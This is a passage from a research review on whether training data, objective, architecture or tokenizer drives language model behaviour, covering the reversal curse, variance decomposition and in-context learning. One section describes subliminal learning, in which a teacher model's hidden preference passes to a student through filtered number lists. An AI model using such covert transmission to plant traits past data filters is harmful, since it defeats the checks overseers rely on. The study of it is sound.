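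The difference in embeddings may affect how well a network learns later tasks. When Fu and colleagues fine-tuned two of the networks on addition, the one trained on ordinary text learned much faster than the one trained on random numbers. But the slower network can't have learned much from random numbers about how numbers relate to anything, so it may have been slower for reasons other than its embeddings.

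### The effect of a single token

The tokenizer also affects predictions on ordinary text. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much a model's probability for a string of characters depends on whether the string has its own token. Tokenizers give tokens mainly to common strings, so simply comparing strings with and without their own token would be misleading. But the usual algorithms add tokens one at a time and stop at an arbitrary number, such as 32,000. Strings just before and just after this cutoff are very similar, so a jump in probability there is probably an effect of the tokenizer.

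In models with fewer than 100 million weights, giving a string its own token raised its log-probability by as much as 2.88 nats on average, which multiplies its probability by about 17. With 850 million weights, the effect was around 1 nat, a factor of 2.7 in probability. If "hello" were near the cutoff and had a probability of 10% as one token, splitting it into two tokens would lower that to about 0.6% in the small model and 3.7% in the larger one. The method measures the effect only near the cutoff, and very common words may behave differently. The tokenizer hardly moved Mayilvahanan and colleagues' curves, but an average loss over whole texts can hide large changes like these in the probability of particular words.

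Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that researchers pay too much attention to optimizers' speed. When a problem has a single lowest point, all good optimizers reach it and differ only in speed. The loss of a neural network has many low points, and different optimizers can settle in different ones. The choice of optimizer therefore biases which solution training finds, much as the choice of architecture does, and Pascanu and colleagues want researchers to design optimizers that favour solutions with particular properties.

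The experiments on numbers modestly support this view. Switching between AdamW and Muon changed κ for the last digit by 3 to 13 points, depending on the architecture. Taking the numbers from other documents lowered κ by 57 points, so in this case a large change to the data mattered much more than the choice between two good optimizers.

### Whether better models differ less

Someone who thinks data matter most can accept these results and reply that they show imperfections, which will shrink as models improve. For ordinary text, this must be true in the limit. Lesci and colleagues prove that giving a string its own token has no effect in a model that matches its source perfectly, and they measured a smaller effect in larger models. Fu and colleagues also examined eight published models with 124 million to 671 billion weights, including two Mamba-type models. All eight had a κ of at least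 98 for division by 2, 5 and 10, so they don't show the large differences found among the small networks.

But improvement doesn't always bring models closer together. Lesci and colleagues found that the effect of having a token grew during training. The effect must have dropped first, because an untrained model that gives all 32,000 tokens equal probability starts with a difference of ln 32,000, or 10.4 nats, between writing a string as one token and as two. The published models also differed on other remainders. For division by 3, κ was 99.4 in a Mamba model with 2.8 billion weights, 73.7 in a Llama model with 3.2 billion and 48.5 in a Falcon-Mamba model with 7 billion. For division by 7, only the largest model, DeepSeek-V3, was clearly above chance. These models were trained on different texts, so we can't tell how much their architectures contribute to the differences, which may disappear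 in larger models.

The reply also applies only to predictions on the kind of text that the source produces. Liu and colleagues' networks had nearly reached the lowest possible loss, but their representations still differed in usefulness. The networks trained on a's and b's had also reached the lowest loss, so a better fit to the same strings could not have made them agree on "abaa". More varied text that included similar openings might have. Predicting how a model will act in a situation that its training text doesn't cover requires an assumption about the network's biases.

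## Experiments that change the objective and keep the data

Shah's argument implies that, for a fixed training text, the choice among reasonable objectives hardly matters. The direct test is to train similar networks on the same text with different objectives. Most researchers who have tried this kept the logarithmic penalty and changed the prediction task, for example by having the network predict a hidden word from the words on both sides. In this section, "objective" therefore means the prediction task, including the order of prediction.

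### Arbitrary objectives

Alajrami and Aletras (2022) ran an extreme version of the test in *How does the pre-training objective affect what large language models learn*. They used BERT, a Transformer that reads a whole passage at once and normally learns by filling in hidden words. They trained it on 2.7 billion tokens of books and Wikipedia with five different objectives. Two were sensible language exercises, restoring hidden words and spotting words that the researchers had shuffled or replaced. The other three were odder. In one, the model predicted only the first character of the hidden word. In another, it predicted the remainder after dividing the sum of the word's character codes (the numbers computers use for letters) by five. In the last, it predicted a label from 0 to 4 that the researchers had assigned at random.

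They then fine-tuned each network on GLUE, a collection of language tests. They also trained small classifiers to predict grammatical properties from the networks' internal representations.

| Objective | GLUE average | Detecting swapped neighbouring words | Tense of the main verb |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restore the hidden word | 79.8 | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| Spot shuffled or replaced words | 79.8 | 91.3% | 87.8% |
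| First character | 76.7 | 85.0% | 86.0% |
| Remainder of the character codes | 75.2 | 82.7% | 88.7% |
| Random label | 56.4 | 68.9% | 72.1% |

The objectives gave fairly similar results, except for the random labels. But to predict the remainder, a network must learn much of what it would need to restore the hidden word, although each answer gives it at most 2.3 bits of information. The codes for "dog" add up to 314, which leaves 4 when divided by 5, and those for "cat" add up to 312, which leaves 2. If the hidden word comes before "barked at the postman", a network can predict the remainder well only if it gives "dog" a higher probability than "cat".

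The random labels have no connection with the text, so a network minimizes its population loss by giving each label a probability of one fifth. The loss is then ln 5, or 1.61 nats, on every passage. This network processed the same 2.7 billion tokens as the others, but nothing in them could lower its population loss below that.

Alajrami and Aletras suggest that data and model size could matter more than the objective. They trained all their networks on the same text, so they did not measure the effect of data, but they did vary size. With the word-restoring objective, the smallest network scored 5.1 points lower on GLUE than the largest. Training the largest network on the remainder task instead lowered its score by a similar amount, 4.6 points. The results fit Shah's claim if a "reasonable" objective is any task that requires predicting something about words from their context.

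### Objectives crossed with architectures

Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022) found larger differences when they compared objectives that developers use, in *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* They trained three architectures on 168 billion tokens of C4. In a causal decoder, the design behind the GPT models, each position can use information only from earlier positions. In a non-causal decoder, positions inside the prompt can also use information from later parts of the prompt. An encoder-decoder processes the prompt with one stack of layers and writes the answer with another. They trained each architecture either to continue texts or to restore hidden stretches of about three tokens.

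Immediately after pretraining, the causal decoder trained to continue texts did best. It averaged 44.2% on one broad set of tests, compared with 43.5% for the non-causal decoder, 39.9% for the encoder-decoder and 32.9% for guessing. Wang and colleagues excluded the networks trained to predict hidden stretches of text because they can't respond usefully to prompts without further training.

The ranking changed after all the networks were fine-tuned on 13 billion tokens of assorted tasks. The encoder-decoder pretrained to restore hidden stretches of text was now the best. The encoder-decoder pretrained to continue text and the causal decoder pretrained to restore hidden stretches were among the worst.

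Changing only the objective moved the encoder-decoder from near the bottom to first place, which is good evidence that the objective matters. But restoring hidden text made the causal decoder worse, so we can't conclude that it is the better objective for C4.

Networks trained on the same text also don't all make the same number of predictions. A causal decoder trained to continue texts predicts every token. The other two architectures start from a random point in each text, so they predict half the tokens on average. Networks trained to restore hidden stretches predict about 18%. The winning encoder-decoder therefore made fewer predictions than the encoder-decoder it beat.

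Wang and colleagues also switched objectives partway through training. A network that had already learned to fill in hidden stretches of text needed another 105 billion tokens to reach the next-token loss that a new network reached after 168 billion. A network switched in the other direction needed only 30% of the tokens that a new one did. Much of what a network learns under one objective is evidently useful under the other, so Shah seems to be partly right.

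In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of networks with 17 million to 1 billion weights on up to 2 trillion tokens. The two networks in each pair had the same data, size and training schedule, but one learned to restore hidden tokens and the other to predict the next token. The networks that restored hidden tokens were better at classifying and retrieving texts, while the next-token networks were better at generating them. On some tests, the objective mattered more than size. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, a network with 400 million weights trained only to restore hidden tokens beat a next-token network with 1 billion.

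This was true even after the larger network received extra training on hidden tokens. That training used at most 50 billion tokens, 2.5% of the original amount, which may be too little to undo a long first phase. By contrast, *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (2025), which used about 100 billion tokens, reports that next-token training followed by training on hidden tokens gave better text representations than training on hidden tokens alone. It seems the order and proportions of two objectives can matter as well as the choice between them.

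Weller and colleagues' pairs also differ in their attention patterns. The networks that restore hidden tokens can attend to both sides of a gap, whereas the next-token networks can attend only to earlier positions. This difference is hard to avoid, because a network that could look ahead while predicting the next token would have the answer in its input. An experiment that replaces next-token prediction therefore usually changes the attention pattern too, and either change could explain a difference in scores. Wang and colleagues' causal decoder trained to restore hidden stretches of text is an exception, but it performed badly.

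### The reversal failure as a failure of the objective

Average scores show that the objective matters, but not how. The reversal failure is more informative because researchers have changed the prediction task, the text and the network separately, often in settings small enough to follow what happens.

The case for blaming the objective is simple. On a text that consists of $a$ followed by $b$, left-to-right training lowers

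$$-\ln q(a) - \ln q(b \mid a).$$

*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* points out that next-token training on text where $a$ precedes $b$ raises the probability of $b$ given $a$ but guarantees nothing about $a$ given $b$. An ideal model would get both right, since all prediction orders share one optimum, but a real network can fit the text in one order and fail in the other. Kitouni and colleagues call this the factorization curse, after the different ways of factorizing a text's probability into successive predictions.

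The experiment tested the idea with made-up pairs of keys and values, each several tokens long. The networks trained on all the pairs, with the key first, and on some sample questions in both directions, from key to value and from value to key. They then had to answer new questions.

| Training | Value from key | Key from value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left to right | 100% | 0% |
| Left to right, plus the same text with its tokens reversed | 100% | 0% |
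| Restore hidden tokens, fixed share hidden | 21% | 22% |
| Restore hidden tokens, random share hidden | 100% | 100% |

The last method, which draws a new share between 0 and 100% for each text, is in effect a masked diffusion model. The fixed share fails partly because names have several tokens. If training hides each token with a probability of 15%, all three tokens of "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" disappear together only 0.3% of the time. The network therefore almost always sees part of the name it is restoring. If the share $r$ is random, they all disappear in

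$$\int_0^1 r^3\,dr = \frac{1}{4}$$

of cases, so the network gets plenty of practice at producing the whole name from its context.

A network could also solve this task by treating every relation as if it worked both ways, which would be wrong in general because Alice may like Bob without Bob liking Alice. Kitouni and colleagues therefore added a third item to each example, so that swapping the two sides of a relation gives a wrong answer. The network trained with a random share of each example hidden still scored 100% in both directions.

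In their main runs, Kitouni and colleagues gave each objective an architecture suited to it. They report in a footnote that results were consistent when they used one architecture for all the objectives. This means that changing the objective was enough to remove the failure, at least in that architecture.

The benefit was much smaller on natural text. Kitouni and colleagues trained networks with 100 million weights on Wikipedia passages and asked about the facts in them. The left-to-right network answered 14% of forward questions and 4.3% of backward ones correctly, while the network trained with a random share of the text hidden answered 11% and 7.9% correctly. They think hiding a random share makes the task harder to learn, because the network has to handle every possible division of a text into what it sees and what it predicts.

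### Curing it with different text

In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) kept left-to-right next-token prediction and changed the text. They trained on each passage twice, once as written and once in reverse order. In the version that worked best on names, the reversed passage kept the words of each name in their usual order, so "Cruise was born in Syracuse to Mary Lee Pfeiffer" would become "Mary Lee Pfeiffer to Syracuse in born was Cruise". Next-token prediction on this line trains the network to produce "Cruise" after "Mary Lee Pfeiffer".

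In a test with invented names, a network trained the standard way never answered correctly in the unseen direction, even though half of the pairs appeared in both directions and the network could have learned the rule from them. Reversing the text while keeping names intact raised accuracy to 100%. Reversing every word gave 95.8% accuracy for two-word names but only 2.0% for five-word names, probably because the network learned to produce long names only backwards. The same problem would explain why plain token reversal didn't help Kitouni and colleagues.

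Golovneva and colleagues also tried the method on larger models. They fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights on invented sentences of the form "[name] is [description]", then gave it the description and asked for the name. It scored 0% after standard fine-tuning, 89.7% when they added reversed text that kept names intact, and 99.0% when they added text with the order of random segments reversed. The gains were modest in full pretraining. They trained models with 1.4 billion weights and asked them to name a celebrity from a parent, allowing ten attempts. A standard model trained on 2 trillion tokens succeeded 3.9% of the time. A model trained on 1 trillion tokens in both directions, with names kept intact in 5% of the reversed text, succeeded 10.4% of the time.

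If the failure disappears while the loss function and the architecture stay the same, the text is one cause of it. But reading reversed text from left to right is almost the same as reading the original from right to left, so we could equally say that Golovneva and colleagues changed the prediction order. Kitouni and colleagues got similar results without reversing the text, by changing the attention mask so that the network predicted half the sequences from right to left. The same intervention can thus count as a change to the data, the objective or the architecture, much as doubling the loss on textbooks can count as a change to the loss or to the data.

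Training with randomly hidden text can teach a network retrieval that training on reversed text does not. Golovneva and colleagues trained models on reversed versions of invented biographies, keeping names intact, then asked for a person's full name. The models were right up to 99% of the time when given all six details from the biography, but almost never when given only the birth date. In the reversed text, the name always comes after all the other details, so the network learns to produce it from the whole set. Kitouni and colleagues trained a network on a smaller set of similar biographies with a random share of the text hidden, and it named 68% of people from the birth date alone. During training it would sometimes have had to restore a name with little else visible. The number of biographies differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that what a network can retrieve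 depends on which combinations of details it has had to work from, as well as on prediction order.

### Curing it with a different network

Wang and Sun (2025) report in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* that left-to-right Transformers can learn to reverse facts if they don't have to process names. They gave each person and each relation a single embedding. Each fact was a triple, such as (Tom, wife, Mary), and the network had to predict the third item from the first two. For one group of people, the training data included each fact in both directions, so that the network could learn that "wife" and "husband" are inverses. For another group, the data included only one direction, and the network was tested on the other.

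A standard GPT-2-style Transformer did well on this test. Its score was the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct answer, which is 1 if the correct answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. With 50,000 people in the first group, the score was about 0.95 whether the network had one layer or 18. When Wang and Sun instead trained on names of two tokens, like a first name and a surname, accuracy in the unseen direction was 0.0% regardless of the network's depth.

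Left-to-right prediction alone is therefore not enough to produce the failure. Wang and Sun propose two reasons why it occurs with names. The first is that the network represents the same person inconsistently. When the person is the subject of a sentence, the lower layers build a representation from the tokens of the name. When the person is the answer, the representation forms in the upper layers, on the way to the output. Nothing forces the two representations to match, so what the network learns about Mary as an answer may not be available when Mary is the subject.

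The second is entanglement. People whose names share a token also share part of the machinery that recognizes them, so learning about one person disturbs what the network has stored about the other. Let $a$ and $b$ be the representations of two people, and let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ be the activity that their names produce in the layer just before. A training step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the first representation by

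$$\Delta a = -\eta\,\|\alpha\|^2\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} \;-\; \eta\,(\alpha\cdot\beta)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial b}.$$

The second term is unwanted. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ each have length 1 and their product is 0.5, half of the change intended for $b$ also affects $a$. The term is zero when the activity is completely separate.

To deal with inconsistency, Wang and Sun built a network that predicts the representation of the next person instead of the tokens of their name. It learned to reverse facts much better than the standard network, but its performance fell as they added layers or let more people share each token. Replacing part of the recognition machinery with a memory layer, which keeps a nearly separate slot for each name, improved the results greatly. A wider network with nearly the same number of effective weights (61.1 million against 61.4 million) gained only a little,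 so the standard layers did not fail for lack of capacity. A standard Transformer with a memory layer still failed, which suggests that separating the names helps only after the network has consistent representations.

Wang and Sun present this as a new model design, but their network also has a new objective. It is trained to pick out the right representation from the others in the same batch instead of predicting tokens. Their comparison between single embeddings and names is cleaner evidence for their view because it keeps next-token prediction in both cases. They acknowledge that the new network works only if the designer knows where in the text each person appears and each name belongs to exactly one person. Ordinary text doesn't meet either of these conditions.

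### Why hiding words is not a complete explanation

Masked diffusion models are the strongest evidence for the objective account, since they handle reversed facts much better than left-to-right models. The usual explanation is that they learn to use context from both sides. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* that this explanation is incomplete.

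Suppose the training text contains "A is B". Hiding the first word gives "? is B", so the network learns to predict A in first place from B in third place. The reversed question, "B is ?", requires predicting A in third place from B in first place, which the network has never been trained to do. The objective doesn't require a network that gets the first prediction right to get the second right, so the objective alone doesn't explain why the learning transfers.

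Jeon and colleagues found an answer for a Transformer with one attention layer. When such a network fills a gap, each visible token adds to the score of each candidate word. The amount that B adds to the score of A is

$$\alpha \cdot Y_{A,B}.$$

$Y_{A,B}$ is stored in the network's weights and measures how strongly B counts as evidence for A. The attention weight $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how much the gap attends to B. Jeon and colleagues call these two parts storage and routing.

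Each training step on "? is B" increases the stored value $Y_{A,B}$, because the slope of the loss with respect to $Y_{A,B}$ is at most $-\alpha(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the network currently gives to A. This slope is negative until the network is certain of A. If $Y_{A,B}$ doesn't depend on B's position, the network can use the same value to answer the reversed question. Whether this works well depends on the attention weight in the new position.

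Suppose the vocabulary has 1,000 tokens, $Y_{A,B}$ is 10, and every candidate except A has a score of 0. If the attention weight in the trained order is 0.8, A gets a score of 8 and a probability of 75%. In the reversed order, a weight of 0.5 gives A a score of 5 and a probability of 13%, while a weight of 0.05 gives it a score of 0.5 and a probability of 0.2%. The network has stored the same fact in all three cases.

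When a left-to-right network trains on "A is B", it instead learns to predict B from A, which increases $Y_{B,A}$. The reversed question depends on $Y_{A,B}$, which stays the same because the network never has to predict A from B. For a text of just two tokens, Jeon and colleagues prove that training can bring the probability of the forward answer as close to 1 as we like while the reversed answer stays at chance. The objective therefore determines which fact the network stores, and the architecture determines whether the network can retrieve that fact when the order changes.

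### Three ways to encode position

If this account is right, how a network encodes word position should affect how well it reverses facts, even when the masked objective and data stay the same. Jeon and colleagues tested three encoding methods.

Learned absolute embeddings add a position vector to each token's vector at the start. The network then treats B in first place and B in third place as different evidence, and can't store a single value for both. The other two methods, RoPE and ALiBi, affect only attention and leave the stored evidence unchanged. RoPE, which most current language models use, rotates the vectors that determine attention by an angle that depends on the distance between two tokens. ALiBi adds a number proportional to that distance to the attention score, so the scores for the two orders differ only by a constant and are perfectly correlated. For RoPE, Jeon and colleagues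 prove only that the correlation is positive on average, under an assumption about the vectors that they call an idealization.

One experiment used one-layer networks trained on sequences of zeros containing one lower-case letter and its upper-case partner, such as d0D. The lower-case letter always came first in training. In the test, the networks had to fill in the lower-case letter, sometimes in the trained order and sometimes with the upper-case letter first.

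| Objective and position encoding | Trained order, length 10 | Reversed order, length 10 | Reversed order, length 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Masked, absolute embeddings | 98.3% | 11.5% | 27.8% |
| Masked, RoPE | 99.3% | 43.1% | 55.7% |
| Masked, ALiBi | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.5% |
| Left to right | 99.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The first three rows have the same objective, the same data and almost the same accuracy in the trained order, yet accuracy in the reversed order at length 10 ranges from 11.5% to 99.8%. The objective alone can't explain this range. The theory predicts the ranking, which supports it better than if it had been fitted to the results afterwards.

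The setting is very simple, however. The networks have one layer, and every relation in the sequences is valid in both directions, so a network that reversed everything would get a perfect score. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't explain how a model learns which relations are reversible, and they warn against concluding that ALiBi is the better encoding in general. A method that makes order less important in this test might do harm where order carries meaning.

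The result also seems hard to reconcile with BERT. Golovneva and colleagues cite earlier work in which models like BERT still showed the reversal failure, even though these models predict hidden words from the context on both sides. Kitouni and colleagues would attribute this to the fixed share of hidden tokens. The work of Jeon and colleagues suggests a second explanation, BERT's learned absolute position embeddings. Both explanations may be right.

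### What the large diffusion models show

Jeon and colleagues then fine-tuned two masked diffusion models, LLaDA (8 billion weights) and Dream (7 billion), and three left-to-right models on facts stated in one direction, and tested them on the same facts in the other direction. On facts that named a parent first and then the child, the diffusion models scored 48.3% and 50.0% in the reversed direction, and the left-to-right models scored 15.9%, 3.0% and 0.5%. On T-REx, a more varied set of facts, the diffusion models scored 81.5% and 35.0%, and no left-to-right model exceeded 2.8%. Qwen-3.5, a left-to-right model designed for reasoning, did no better than the other left-to-right models.

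The advantage of the diffusion models therefore extends beyond toy networks, but it is less clear that storage and routing explain it. Jeon and colleagues looked for three signs of their mechanism in LLaDA and Dream and found them all. The attention scores for the two orders were positively correlated, training steps that helped with the forward question also tended to help with the reversed one, and the probability of the correct reversed answer rose during training on forward facts alone. We would expect these results if the theory held in deep networks, but other mechanisms could also produce them. The one-layer experiment was convincing because it changed the position encoding, and Jeon and colleagues did not do this in the large models.

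The comparison with left-to-right models does not isolate the objective, because the five published models did not all go through the same pretraining. Dream is a particularly mixed case because its developers converted it from a left-to-right model. Jeon and colleagues suggest that some of that model's bias may remain, which could explain Dream's lower score on T-REx, but they did not test this.

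### A cause relative to a background

These experiments clarify what it could mean to say that the objective causes the reversal failure. In a one-layer, left-to-right network with absolute embeddings, trained on facts in one order, changing the objective is necessary to fix the failure but far from sufficient. Changing only the position encoding should not help, because the network still never stores the evidence needed to answer the reversed question. Changing only the objective gives 11.5% on reversed questions, and changing both gives 99.8%.

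Someone who starts with the masked network and absolute embeddings would reach a different conclusion. That network already has a suitable objective, and changing its position encoding removes the failure. By the definition of a root, the position encoding is therefore a root of the failure in this network, but not in the left-to-right one.

A new objective is not always necessary. Golovneva and colleagues removed the failure by adding reversed text, if that counts as a change to the data rather than the objective, and Wang and Sun removed it by giving each person a single embedding. Next-token prediction does cause the failure in Transformers that read names as sequences of tokens and learn from text in which many facts appear in only one order. Nearly all large language models so far fit that description, which is presumably why researchers found it natural to blame the objective alone.

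Contrary to Shah, the experiments show that changing the objective while keeping the data fixed can make a very large difference, even between objectives that would agree in an ideal model. They also show that the size of this difference depends on the architecture.

### The missing experiment

One large experiment could mostly settle whether all this holds in large models. It would train 12 models from scratch on the same text, each with several billion weights, to cover every combination of objective (left-to-right or masked prediction), position encoding (absolute embeddings, RoPE or ALiBi) and reversed passages (with or without). Preferably, each model would be trained more than once. The text would include invented facts, each stated in one order only. Some would use relations that work both ways and others relations that don't, so that a model could not succeed by reversing everything.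 Since any-order models learn more slowly, as Xue and colleagues found, the experiment should compare models trained on equal amounts of text and also models with equal accuracy on the forward questions.

If the masked models again differed widely by position encoding, Jeon and colleagues' explanation would have passed its hardest test. If they all reversed facts equally well, deep networks would seem to have another way to recognize a fact in a new position. For instance, the early layers might learn to separate a token's identity from its position. In that case, the objective-only account would be close to correct for the models people use in practice. If training on reversed passages made the left-to-right models as good at reversing facts as the masked ones, developers could get the benefit without giving up next-token prediction.

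The experiment would leave out Wang and Sun's proposal, because nobody yet has a reliable way to find the people and things in ordinary text and give each its own representation. Their explanation could still be tested indirectly, by checking whether models do worse on invented people whose names share tokens with many other names.

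## Whether the contributions can be added up

In the experiments on reversed facts, the benefit of switching to masked prediction depended on how the network encoded position. According to the fourth view, cases like this are normal, and the contributions cannot be apportioned. If the effect of the objective depends on the architecture and the data, no one can say how much of a finding is due to the objective without specifying both. Geneticists argued about genes and environment in the same way decades ago, and their arguments also apply to language models.

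### Bricks and mortar

In the early 1970s, researchers were arguing over how much of the variation in IQ scores to attribute to genes. Lewontin (1974), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, objected that they could not learn what they wanted to know from their statistical methods. If two men build a wall and both lay bricks, we can compare their contributions by counting the bricks each laid. If one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks would be absurd. The same objection applies to Shah's comparison of the bits in a dataset with the bits in an objective.

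Scientists usually avoid this problem by studying differences. They can't say how many centimetres of a man's height come from his genes, but they can ask how much of the variation in height across a population is associated with genetic differences. Analysis of variance splits the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) into a share for each factor and a share for their interaction. To apply it to language models, we would score many trained models on some behaviour and calculate the share of the variance associated with each factor, such as architecture or data.

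Lewontin replied that this answers a different question. The shares depend on how common each genotype and each environment is, so they describe one population at one time. Even when genetic differences account for all the variation in a trait, a simple change of environment can alter the trait completely, which is why doctors can treat inherited disorders of metabolism. He thought researchers should instead study the norm of reaction, a table or curve that gives the result for every combination of genotype and environment.

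### A behaviour that needs two ingredients

Suppose a behaviour appears in a model only if the model has architecture T and was trained on data B. Let $p$ be the share of models with T and $q$ the share trained on B, and suppose the two are independent. A model scores 1 if it shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't, so the mean score is $pq$ and the variance is $pq(1-pq)$. Models with T have an average score of $q$ and the others have 0. The variance splits into

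$$\underbrace{p(1-p)\,q^2}_{\text{architecture}} \;+\; \underbrace{q(1-q)\,p^2}_{\text{data}} \;+\; \underbrace{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}_{\text{interaction}}.$$

The shares change with the mix of models:

| Models with T | Models trained on B | Architecture | Data | Interaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 90% | 50% | 9% | 82% | 9% |
| 50% | 90% | 82% | 9% | 9% |
| 90% | 90% | 47% | 47% | 5% |

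The mechanism is the same in every row, but a researcher who surveyed the second population would conclude that data matter about nine times as much as architecture, and one who surveyed the third would conclude the opposite. The last row is the most misleading, because the two separate effects explain 95% of the variance even though neither ingredient does anything without the other.

We can't even use the shares to predict what would happen if we removed one source of variation. In the first population the variance is 0.1875, a third of which is associated with architecture. If developers gave every model T, half the models would show the behaviour, and the variance would rise to 0.25 rather than fall by a third. If they removed T from every model, the variance would fall to zero. Lewontin makes the same point about fixing an environment or a genotype.

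Nearly all large language models learn by next-token prediction. If every model in a survey has the same objective, the objective accounts for none of the variance between them, even for a finding that would disappear under any other objective. The same limit applies to Mayilvahanan and colleagues' comparison, which included only standard loss functions.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

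Real findings can depend on two ingredients in roughly this way. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) studied in-context learning with pictures of handwritten characters. Each training sequence had eight labeled pictures and then a ninth whose label the network had to predict. A character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorize the labels. In some sequences, which Chan and colleagues called bursty, the ninth character had appeared three times among the first eight, so the network could look up the answer instead. They tested the networks on new characters with randomly assigned labels, where a network could do better than chance only by using the labels earlier in the sequence.

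Transformers learned to do this only if the training data included both bursty sequences and many rare characters. Two older recurrent designs, which carry information forward in a running state, never did better than chance, even with the same data and number of weights. Chan and colleagues concluded that both data and architecture are key.

The evidence on data has held up better than the evidence on architecture. Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2023), in *Is attention required for ICL?*, repeated the test with thirteen architectures and 1,512 training runs. No architecture learned from the prompt without bursty sequences. When half the sequences were bursty, Llama 2 and Hyena usually did, while GPT-2 and several others did so consistently only at 90%. The recurrent networks still failed on average, but all three kinds succeeded in their best runs when at least 90% of the sequences were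 bursty. Architecture therefore seems to affect how readily a network learns to use its context more than whether it can. So architecture explains none of the variation in this ability when no sequences are bursty, and a good deal of it when half are.

Whether bursty data is needed depends on the rest of the setup. In other tasks, Lee and colleagues changed the correct answers from prompt to prompt, so memorizing could not help, and all thirteen architectures learned from the examples. Training time matters too. *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) reports that repeating information within a sequence made the ability appear about four times as fast, but it does not treat repetition as a strict requirement. A researcher who stopped training early could therefore conclude that a combination does not work when it is only slow. According to *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in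 Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026), earlier work found that without bursty data and rare items the ability appears after much more training or not at all.

Chan and colleagues' networks predicted labels for pictures, but something similar probably happens with text. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) studies attention components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. It relates whether these components form to how often pairs of tokens recur within a context and how reliably the second token follows the first. The components were very weak or did not form when the context was only 32 tokens long. These experiments show that data, architecture and context length interact. The researchers did not vary the objective, so the experiments don't measure its part in the interaction.

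### A preference hidden in numbers

In subliminal learning, the effect of the training data depends on the weights that a network starts with. Alex Cloud and colleagues described it in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) sets out the procedure. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They throw away any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, and train a second model, the student, on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes answers that it loves cats.

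According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), the original result holds when the teacher and student share a base model, meaning both start from the same pretrained weights. Cloud and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason. If two networks start from the same weights, a training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's also tends to move its weights in the teacher's direction. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between two unrelated models, OLMo and Qwen. After training on numbers from an OLMo teacher that favoured cats, the Qwen student showed the preference in 1.2% of its answers, down from 2.0% before training. These results suggest that a shared starting point is strictly required.

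The contributions can't simply be added up, at least in small models. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used 160-million-weight versions of Pythia, a family of openly documented models, that differed in their initial random weights, the order of their pretraining data, or both. For each student trained on a biased teacher's numbers, they trained controls on numbers from an unbiased model. They then counted how many students gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control did.

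| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median rise in probability among those students |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything (same pretrained model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Some transfer occurred in every row more often than chance would produce. It also occurred between Pythia and OLMo models, but it was far stronger when the student started from the same pretrained model as the teacher. The last column leaves out students that did not beat every control, so it overstates the typical effect, especially in the lower rows. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often required long training that also made the students worse at predicting text.

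Tang and colleagues also paired teachers and students from different stages of pretraining. They could predict most of the variation in transfer by giving each teacher and each student a number and multiplying the two, with a correction for pairs from nearby stages. This explained about 95% to 98% of the variation within their thirteen Pythia grids. To see what it means, suppose that two teachers have strengths of 0.2 and 0.8 and two students have strengths of 0.5 and 1. The transfer is then:

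| | Weaker student | Stronger student |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weaker teacher | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Stronger teacher | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Using the stronger teacher raises transfer by 0.3 with one student and 0.6 with the other, so the contributions don't add up. But it multiplies transfer by four with both students, so the contributions would add up exactly if we measured the logarithm of transfer instead. Whether two ingredients interact can therefore depend on how we measure the result, and a simple rule can sometimes describe an interaction well.

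### Seven recipes crossed with seven corpora

In other cases, simply adding the contributions works quite well. In a 2026 experiment, researchers took one published model recipe (the architecture, optimizer and training settings, but not the data) and one public corpus for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained a small model with each of the 49 combinations. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The corpora ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, which is much larger and more carefully filtered.

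The researchers scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. They predicted each score by adding a fixed amount for the recipe and a fixed amount for the corpus to the overall average. These predictions explained 88% of the variance. The remaining 12% includes noise, so the interaction between recipe and corpus could account for less than that. The researchers concluded that improvements in recipes and data are mostly independent, so a better corpus helps with almost any recipe.

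They also calculated that, at their largest budget, switching from the 2019 corpus to the 2025 one reduced the computing needed to reach the same score by a factor of 12.0. Changing the recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7. These results are evidence against the view that nothing general can be said. The grid gave equal weight to every combination, so the popularity of a recipe could not distort the shares, and it covered changes that developers made over six years.

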